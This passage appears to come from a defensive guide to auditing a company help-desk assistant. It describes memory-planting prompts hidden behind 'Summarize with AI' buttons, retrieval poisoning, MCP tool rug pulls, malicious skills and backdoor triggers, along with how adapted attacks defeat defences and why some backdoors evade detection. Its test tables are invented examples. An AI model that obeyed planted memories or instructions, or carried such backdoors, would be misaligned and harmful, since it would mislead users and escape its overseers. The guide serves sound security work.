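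*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a bad answer to the phrase that caused it. In the paper's example, the system answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, although one of the three retrieved passages correctly names Canberra. The method blanks out the passages that contain "Sydney" one at a time and replays the question. It then does the same with sentences in the passage that most affects the answer, and finally shortens the sentence responsible to the smallest part whose removal still changes the answer. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases per round, so a company can use it on a model it can reach only through an interface.

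The method's average overlap with the planted text, where 1 is an exact match, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across five attacks on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. Methods that flag whole passages did far worse. On the first dataset, more than 90% of the text they marked was not planted. Deleting only the planted phrase lets the company keep the rest of a useful help page.

These scores cover only wrong answers that match a claim in a retrieved passage. On the harder dataset, five of the six models gave other wrong answers in a quarter to a half of trials, and the method doesn't try to trace those. The sixth model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer at least 88% of the time. Declining protects the employee from a false answer, but the planted text has still stopped the assistant from answering the question.

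### Recommendations planted in memories

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were planting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts meant to plant such recommendations, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons are advertised as a way to improve visibility in AI answers.

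The figures count attempts to alter an assistant's memory, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Still, a filter that checks only retrieved pages would miss these attempts because the text arrives in the user's own prompt.

The help desk can search its email, chat and web logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". It should then check the saved memories of anyone who clicked one. The employee should recognise each memory, and each should link to the conversation that produced it. If the assistant doesn't record where its memories come from, the company should add that record before doing anything more elaborate.

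### How long a planted memory stays dangerous

A false memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, later retrieves it and then acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately on six models, using 700 combinations of a document and a false memory.

When the models could save memories themselves, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about the user's preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories meant to make an agent take some action, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a later conversation on a related subject, the software retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated subjects. Once a related memory was in the model's context, it influenced 42% to 89% of conversations.

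Multiplying the three rates gives a rough estimate of the overall risk, which is about 50% for GPT-5.5 and false preferences (99.8% × 92% × 54%). The separate rates also show where to intervene. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about actions, but when one was already stored, it acted on that memory in 60% of related conversations. A company that switches to a more resistant model should therefore clear the old memories first.

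An auditor looking for such a memory should ask questions close to its subject. A planted preference for one laptop maker will probably not show up in a conversation about passwords.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared attacks that take effect immediately with attacks that wait for a later request. It tested seven models on 1,896 cases, with the planted content in the earlier conversation, a memory or a reusable skill. When the content was a false fact, such as the wrong product number, 0.7% of immediate attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 63.3% of attacks that planted the fact in a skill. A model's score on immediate attacks can therefore be a poor measure of the risk from its stored data.

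In the same study, when planted instructions targeted memory, the models tried to save something in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. The planted content may still be in memory after an attack fails, even though the defence appears to have worked. With Qwen3.5-Plus, another request in a new conversation raised the success rate among saved instructions from 41.0% to 85.6%. An audit should therefore inspect the memories after every failed attack, because starting a new conversation does not fix the problem.

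### Defences against false memories

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models. Without any defence, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions lowered this to 21.4%, and using a model to mark unsafe tool results lowered it to 19.8%. The best defence, a monitor that also checked each new memory or skill before the agent saved it, still let 16.4% of attacks succeed.

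Pulipaka and colleagues also tested two defences against a second set of attacks, adapted to each defence. One defence used instructions that software had refined against attacks. The other used simpler instructions and marked outside documents as untrusted. The table gives the share of false preferences that each model saved.

| Model | Refined instructions, fixed attack | Refined instructions, adapted attack | Marked documents, fixed attack | Marked documents, adapted attack |
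|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.)

Filters and warnings tested only on fixed attacks generally look better than they are, because a real attacker can reword an attack that fails. From the fixed attack alone, the help desk would have expected refined instructions on Kimi-K2.6 to let through about one false memory in 16, but they let through nearly two in three against the adapted attack. The best defence also depends on the model, so the company has to test the combination of model and defence it will use.

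A scanner that reads documents before the assistant does may also help. The best one that Pulipaka and colleagues tried located planted text with a score above 0.96 out of 1. Probes of a model's internal activity also separated clean documents from planted ones (AUC above 0.95) after training on as few as 125 documents. The researchers recommend combining such detection with limits on what the assistant can save. For the help desk, the simplest limit is for the assistant to ask the employee before saving any memory that comes from a file or web page.

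### Tools that change after approval

Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The server that provides a tool sends the tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the model reads these when it decides what to do. The supplier can change the description or the inputs at any time. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a supplier gets a harmless tool approved and then makes it harmful.

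*ETDI* (2025) explains why nobody may notice when a tool's definition changes after approval. The software typically records that the user approved a tool with a certain name, and doesn't compare the tool's full definition with the approved one before each use. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that the supplier can also redirect the tool to another server, or change its code while the description stays the same.

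*SchemaCaps* (2026) examined how current software responds when an approved tool starts accepting more powerful inputs. In the test, a file-reading tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained a field for an outside web address. Vercel's AI toolkit accepted the change silently unless the developer had switched on a check. The code for VS Code, Microsoft's editor, showed that earlier approvals would still apply after such a change. One scanner gave no warning because it hashed only the description.

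Changes to tool servers are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the records of all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had changed a description or address while keeping the same names. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host. Most of these changes are presumably harmless, but the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a tool's instructions have changed.

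Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% got a new description. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the established servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends checking an item again whenever its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of everything. (These descriptions are short registry blurbs, so the full tool descriptions that a model reads may change at a different rate.)

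The help desk should hash each tool's complete definition, including its inputs and server address. If the hash changes, the help desk should suspend the tool until someone has read what changed. This takes some staff time. In the *SchemaCaps* data, the rule would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them only for a changed description or title. Skipping those 807 would save work but could miss an instruction to the model placed in a description. The company has only a few tools, so it can check every change.

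A matching hash doesn't show that a tool behaves as before, because its code runs on the supplier's server. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same requests to a set of tools for 77 days. Seven tools drifted, and on one measure drift rose from 0.10 after a day to its maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while the pinned version number did not change. Nobody established whether these changes were attacks or ordinary updates. The help desk could run a similar check on its laptop lookup tool by asking about the same ten test laptops every night.

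### Scans of public skill registries

Skills need the same checks, and they can also contain scripts that run on the company's machines. Several teams scanned public registries in 2026 and reviewed the suspicious skills.

| Scan | Skills scanned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 confirmed malicious |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 620 flagged, 400 confirmed malicious |
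| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 83% of the flags that reviewers could settle were confirmed malicious |

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills, 0.16% of those it examined, and a single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity. Registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed about 0.27% of its skills as malicious, including 262 previously unreported ones in three registries that already claimed to run security checks. Scanning is also cheap. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), having a language model read all 134,934 skills in full would have cost about $76.

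A registry's share of malicious skills can be low on average but high for a short time. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had put more than 800 malicious skills into the registry ClawHub, roughly 20% of its contents at the time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills there but notes that there wasn't enough time to review everything that had been flagged. It also counted copies with different names as separate skills. Counts from different teams are therefore hard to compare.

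The registries' own warnings are less useful. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 46.8% of skills in ClawHub were marked as suspicious, compared with 23% in Skills.sh and 6% in SkillsDirectory. The large scans found few malicious skills, so most of these warnings are probably false.

Scanners also disagree about individual skills. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four scanners on 386 skills. In 79.9% of cases, only one of the four reported the problem. For example, one scanner blocked a skill that passed an access token to a script in a way that could expose the token, but the other three let the skill pass. A pass from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe, so the help desk should have a programmer read any skill before installing it and keep its hash. The company probably needs only a handful of skills.

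Tool descriptions with hidden instructions seem to be rarer. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions across four partly overlapping registries. But pattern-matching scanners can't measure such problems precisely. Kraishan checked 294 findings from one such scanner by hand and found that 56% were correct overall, and 17% for one type of flaw.

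### Reporting an injection test

An injection test places harmless instructions in run-time data and measures how often the assistant follows them. The report should give the attack success rate for each task, because an average can hide a high rate on one task. It should also give the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes with the defence on, because an assistant that resists injection by ignoring every document is of little use. The results in this example are invented, with 50 trials in each cell.

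| Task | Attacks that succeed, defence off | Attacks that succeed, defence on | Tasks completed, defence off | Tasks completed, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a help page | 14 | 1 | 47 | 46 |
| Summarise an attached file | 22 | 3 | 45 | 44 |
| Reset a password | 4 | 0 | 48 | 29 |

With the defence on, 4 of 150 attacks (2.7%) succeed, but the rate for attached files is 6%. The defence also stops the assistant from completing 19 of the 48 password resets it completed without it. The company might use the defence for files and help pages but protect password resets another way, such as by asking the employee to confirm each one.

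Each rate needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which Kraishan used for the registry census, works well for rare events. If k of n attacks succeed and p = k/n, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 50 trials, the interval runs from 2% to 16%. For no successes in 50, it runs from 0% to 7%, so the report shouldn't describe password resets as immune.

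An attacker can also plant more than one page, so the report should state how many tries each rate allows.

It should also state what counts as success and how the testers checked it. Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable to judge whole agent sessions, so they wrote fixed rules that checked the tool log for the unwanted action. Human reviewers agreed with the rules' results in 97% of the 100 cases they reviewed. At the help desk, such a rule might check whether the password tool ran for anyone other than the employee who asked.

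The choice of attack can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the false preferences when Pulipaka and colleagues used an older attack, and 99.8% when they used their own. The report should therefore list the attacks used and whether the testers could adapt them to the defence. A defence tested only against a public list of old attacks needs to be tested again by people who know how it works.

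Niu and colleagues found that the software around a model can strongly affect whether attacks succeed. They ran 406 tasks on 15 combinations of five models and three agent platforms, and overall attack success ranged from 20% to 70%. The success rate against GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% on a platform with extra protection, partly because that platform had removed features that attackers could use. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform. On platforms without the extra protection, malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's own software, succeeded every time with every model.

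Newer models have replaced these, so the help desk shouldn't rely on the exact figures. It should repeat its own test whenever it changes the model, the platform or the standing instructions, even if the change adds a defence, because the protected platform made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to some kinds of attack.

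## Confirming a finding, and what a clean result can prove

Suppose one of these checks finds that the help-desk assistant recommends one laptop maker far more often than usual when a question contains the words "for the quarterly refresh". Before anyone deletes tickets or questions a technician, the auditor has to find out whether the effect is real, which words cause it and how it got there. The auditor should first copy the model, tickets, help pages and logs, because a repair can destroy the evidence.

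### Testing a suspected trigger

1. Reproduce the effect. A colleague puts the phrase into 50 new questions, using the same version and settings. The questions that led to the discovery don't count, because the auditor picked the phrase for doing well on them.
2. Shorten the phrase one word at a time until the effect drops.
3. Try near variants: similar words, and the same words elsewhere in the question.
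4. Send everything to a clean sibling, a model fine-tuned from the same base by the same recipe but without the suspect data.
5. Try unrelated phrases of the same length.

These invented results show how many of 50 answers recommend the maker.

| Words added to the question | Assistant | Clean sibling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| "for the quarterly refresh" | 45 | 6 |
| "quarterly refresh" | 44 | 5 |
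| "quarterly" | 7 | 4 |
| "refresh" | 9 | 5 |
| "annual refresh" | 31 | 6 |
| "planned replacement" | 28 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrases | 5 | 5 |

The effect is real, and the sibling model doesn't show it, so neither the base model nor ordinary fine-tuning explains it. "Planned replacement" shares no words with the original phrase, "quarterly refresh," but still works more than half the time, so the trigger is probably the subject of replacing laptops on a schedule. A filter for the original phrase would miss many of the prompts that cause the effect.

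Such loose triggers are common, which is why Khilar describes the recovered word as equivalent to the trigger and not as the trigger itself. Position can also matter, so an auditor who tries a trigger only at the end of a prompt might dismiss a real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a backdoor in a Llama model that worked on 66% of 50 harmful requests with the trigger at the start, but only 18% with it at the end.

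The unrelated phrases matter most when the payload is compliance with harmful requests. If they work nearly as well as the candidate, the auditor has only found a model that is easy to jailbreak. If the candidate also works on the sibling, it is probably an ordinary jailbreak. A general weakness that the sibling lacks is still worth reporting, because crude poisoning often has side effects. Hughes and colleagues built backdoored models whose accuracy on a test of truthfulness differed from that of clean fine-tunes by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points.

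### Triggers that nobody planted

A phrase can pass all of these tests and still be harmless. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The phrase switches on a behaviour much as a planted trigger does, and there are almost endless phrases like it, so a search for anything that changes behaviour will raise many false alarms. A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Hughes and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend against a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

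An auditor can evidently find a candidate trigger without knowing the payload, since Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's weight test both recovered triggers that way. But each relies on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. Khilar's test detects only effects of the fine-tuning, so it should not flag "Respond Spanish:" if the base model already follows that instruction. Judging whether a candidate is malicious also requires knowing what the company wants. The purchasing department, for example, might have asked for the system to recommend one maker for scheduled replacements.

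Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about training data for image classifiers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. In another demonstration, they left the training data unchanged. A standard image collection has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else could make the model label it "tennis ball". Most definitions would count that as a backdoor, even though nobody had planted it.

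Without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, planted and natural patterns are indistinguishable. Existing defences assume, for example, that planted items form a separate group inside the network, or that the trigger is small. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data, where strength is the effect of one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

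Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the pattern after training on exactly k other examples that contain it. If some natural pattern is stronger than the planted one, they argue, it would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to remove weaknesses, but it doesn't help identify a culprit. "Mind the step!" might well be the strongest pattern in the tickets, and only the ticket records show that a conscientious technician typed it.

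### Establishing the cause

To test whether the suspect tickets caused the effect, the company retrains from the same starting checkpoint without them. It also needs a control run that leaves out the same number of other laptop tickets, because removing any large batch of laptop tickets could change the recommendations. The company should train each version several times. If the maker's share falls from 90% to about 10% in every run without the suspect tickets and stays near 90% in the controls, those tickets almost certainly caused the effect.

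Khaddaj and colleagues estimated g(k) for one planted pattern by training 100,000 models on random halves of a small image collection. The help desk could do a rough version by training with none, a quarter, half and all of the suspect tickets. An effect that grows with the number of tickets is better evidence than a single comparison. If the effect persists without any of the suspect tickets, the rule is in the downloaded model or in tickets that the auditor hasn't identified.

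For run-time data, the auditor can test a finding by replaying the question without the suspect page or memory. The auditor should then put the item back and check that the behaviour returns.

The company can't retrain a model whose training data it doesn't have. If the downloaded model already reacts to the phrase, and its hash matches the publisher's, the company knows the rule came with the file but not who put it there. The report should give the cause as unknown, and the company should tell the publisher.

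### What repairs achieve

The most reliable repair is to discard the affected model and retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on the bad data. The help desk already did this when it tested the cause, so it can keep the new model. A company that can't retrain this way has to repair the model it has.

Many companies would start by training a backdoored model further on clean data. Khilar did this with 17 backdoored models for one pass through the data, and the backdoors still worked 99% of the time on average. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, got the same result with about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

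Unlearning works better because it targets the trigger directly. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then taught a model to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by normal text. This sometimes disabled other triggers too. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and unlearn their own backdoors in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

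Removing an unknown backdoor by unlearning other backdoors would be valuable, because it wouldn't require finding the attacker's trigger. But triggers that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoor. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether the method had removed an unknown backdoor.

Pruning switches off the neurons that a backdoor depends on. The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* changes 0.1% of a model's neurons. Across six open models, it cut attack success by more than 95% and kept about 97% of normal performance. The 95% is a relative reduction, so a backdoor that worked 80% of the time might still work 4% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. The method looks for triggers that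 make harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, so it may not find a backdoor that makes the model favor a laptop maker.

Once the auditor knows a word from the trigger, the simplest fix, deleting that word from every prompt, can be the best. Khilar compared it with editing the weights so that the early layers ignore the word. Across six backdoors that had worked every time, the average success rate fell to 10% after the edit and 5% with deletion. Deletion also didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. However, it protects only systems that run the filter, whereas the edit stays with the model when somebody copies it. Neither method helps much against a broad trigger such as scheduled replacements, because employees need to ask about those.

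Every repair produces a model that nobody has audited. One of Khilar's edits cut attack success to 3% but also lowered accuracy on normal questions from 87% to 67%. The help desk should therefore repeat its original test plan, including the ordinary tasks and the tests of suspicions that found nothing the first time. It should also test the confirmed trigger and its variants in questions that were not used in the repair, because the model may pass on the repair questions only because it learned them.

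### What zero hits prove

Suppose the repaired assistant then answers 3,000 prompts without once showing the payload. The formula for sampling training data, used in reverse, gives the highest payload rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, where N is the number of prompts:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%. An assistant that answers 2,000 questions a day could still show the payload twice a day.

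The formula assumes independent trials. If the auditor sent 300 different questions ten times each, and the payload depends mainly on the question, the test is closer to 300 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit rises to about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the test prompts must represent those in real use, and that the system must not pass just because it is familiar with the test.

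If none of the 3,000 prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored assistant would answer all of them normally, just as a clean one would. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether that backdoor exists. An auditor who thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 200 chance of such a backdoor has no reason to change that estimate.

Drawing the prompts at random from the company's logs helps if employees sometimes use the trigger by accident. The table assumes 2,000 questions a day and a trigger that always works.

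| How often real questions contain the trigger | Chance that 3,000 random ones include it | Payloads per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 7 |
| Only when an attacker supplies it | 0% | As many as the attacker wants |

In the lower rows, the 0.1% limit is correct for ordinary questions, but it does not mean there is a 99.9% chance that the assistant has no backdoor.

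Kaur measures how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind by dividing its probability for a bad model by its probability for a good one. If a bad model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a good one to 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A better-chosen test can give stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a test draws out the behaviour from 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a single clean run gives a ratio of 0.11. Matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

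For a whole audit, the ratio is (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate). With a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a clean result would lower a 1 in 200 chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 1,600. But those rates have to come from test models with the kind of backdoor in question. If the detection rate is zero, as it was for Lamerton and Roger's least-informed testers, a clean result does not lower the odds of a backdoor.

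### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

More prompts and better tests can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors no practical audit can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

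Their first construction works on any classifier and adds a check for a digital signature. An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input that the backdoor affects. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. It doesn't cover an auditor who has the weights and might notice the check. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since the researchers showed that backdoors of this type can survive it.

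The second construction does withstand an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer.

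Later work covers more kinds of model, including pretrained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters (2026)*. Because such a model has only one set of weights, the paper's proof compares the backdoored version with clean versions that have random noise added. An auditor with the publisher's original file could still see that the weights had changed and ask why.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show that the backdoored and honest versions of certain deep networks are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. For the result to apply, the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The result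 also concerns a particular type of backdoor, which lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, so finding one wouldn't prove tampering. The backdoor lets its owner find these pairs easily.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe work from 2024 that extends undetectable backdoors to some language models. The method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs.

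#### Kaneko's reply

Most backdoors that concern auditors of language models come from poisoned examples, and the theory is more encouraging for these. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, starts from the fact that the model has to learn the trigger rule. The attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and training produces a model that tells them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore could not plant a rule that was too hard for this defender to learn.

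Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. The attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers. Neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

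The argument holds only if the defender has the weights and representative, labelled examples of the trigger, and the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen the payload has no triggered examples to learn from. The result is most useful after an incident, when the logs contain both bad and normal answers and the company wants to know what else would set off the backdoor.

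| Work | How the backdoor gets in | Models covered | What it means for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | A direct change to the model | Any classifier | Queries alone can't reveal it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Rigged randomness in training | Two simple kinds of network | Nor can the weights, with realistic computing power |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Changed weights | Pretrained image classifiers | No efficient test separates it from a clean model with noise |
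| Bogdanov and colleagues | A rigged random first layer | Some deep networks | Even unlimited computing power hardly helps |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | Any model trained this way | With enough labelled examples, the trigger rule can be learned |

These results are compatible because they involve different attackers. Kaneko's limit applies to someone who can only slip examples into the help desk's tickets. It offers no protection against the publisher of the downloaded model, who could have set the weights directly.

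#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and an attacker may have made 3 + 4 one of them. To find 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 9, and asks the program for 3 + 9, then 4 − 9, then the sum of the two results. The attacker can't predict which sums the user will ask for. If errors in the three sums are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

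The method works because the answers to different addition problems are related in a known way. The researchers extend it to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody knows such a form for "Which laptop should I order?", so the help desk can't use the method.

### Where assurance should come from

Researchers disagree about how much auditing the finished model can contribute. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee would rely mainly on securing the training process, with tamper-proof logs, checks on stored models and approval by several teams before a new model is deployed. Banerjee argues that these measures mostly need implementing, whereas auditing models and filtering data are fundamentally hard problems that need much more research. The security measures would slow developers down, which may be why companies haven't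 adopted all of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that a customer could prevent rigged randomness by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the developer ran the agreed program. They acknowledge that this suits a customer who is only renting computing power. A customer who also relies on the developer's expertise has no agreed program to check.

Hughes and colleagues instead assume that the auditor has no training data, either because an attacker deleted the poisoned examples or because the auditor works for another organisation. Most companies that download a model are in this position and can audit it only by inspecting the model itself.

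Forethought's January 2026 research note compares three levels of protection for AI developers. Under Plan C, developers only audit the finished model, which Forethought suspects is what leading companies do now. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping the model afterwards. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end, but would still put about 55% of new research effort into it, against 40% for Plan A, because developers may build very capable systems before they have such records. Forethought also guesses that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, which is hard to reconcile with Lamerton and Roger's results.

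A third approach is to limit what a deployed model can do, so that a missed backdoor causes less harm. In some experiments that Forethought proposes, defenders would succeed without detecting the poisoning if their controls stopped the model from doing anything harmful. At the help desk, asking employees to confirm each password reset would protect against even an undetectable backdoor, as long as the confirmation doesn't depend on the model. But no permission setting will stop the assistant from recommending the wrong laptop, because it has to be allowed to give advice.

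The help desk can completely secure its own tickets and limit every tool, but it can only inspect the downloaded model. If a hidden rule in that model could do serious damage despite the limits, a clean inspection isn't a good enough reason to use the model.

### What the audit report should state

A reader who wasn't present should be able to tell from the report how much the result is worth. It should state:

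- the exact versions and hashes of the model, standing instructions, tools and data, and the dates of the tests
- what the auditors had access to and what they asked for but didn't get
- the suspicions they wrote down beforehand, the ones they added later, and the result for each
- where the prompts came from, how many were different, how often each was repeated, and the resulting upper limit
- each check's detection rate and false-positive rate, and the test models those figures come from
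- any signs that the model recognised the tests
- for each finding, the success rates with and without the trigger, the results for variants and the clean sibling, and whether the cause is proven, suspected or unknown
- any repairs, and the results of the repeated audit
- which changes to the system would make the results out of date

The summary needs the same precision, since many people will read nothing else. They may take "No backdoors found" to mean that there are none. A better version for the help desk would be: "In 3,000 different questions drawn at random from last year's logs, the assistant never showed the unwanted preference for a laptop maker. At 95% confidence, it would show that preference in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions. The auditors did not have the downloaded model's training data, and they cannot rule out a trigger that these questions did not contain."
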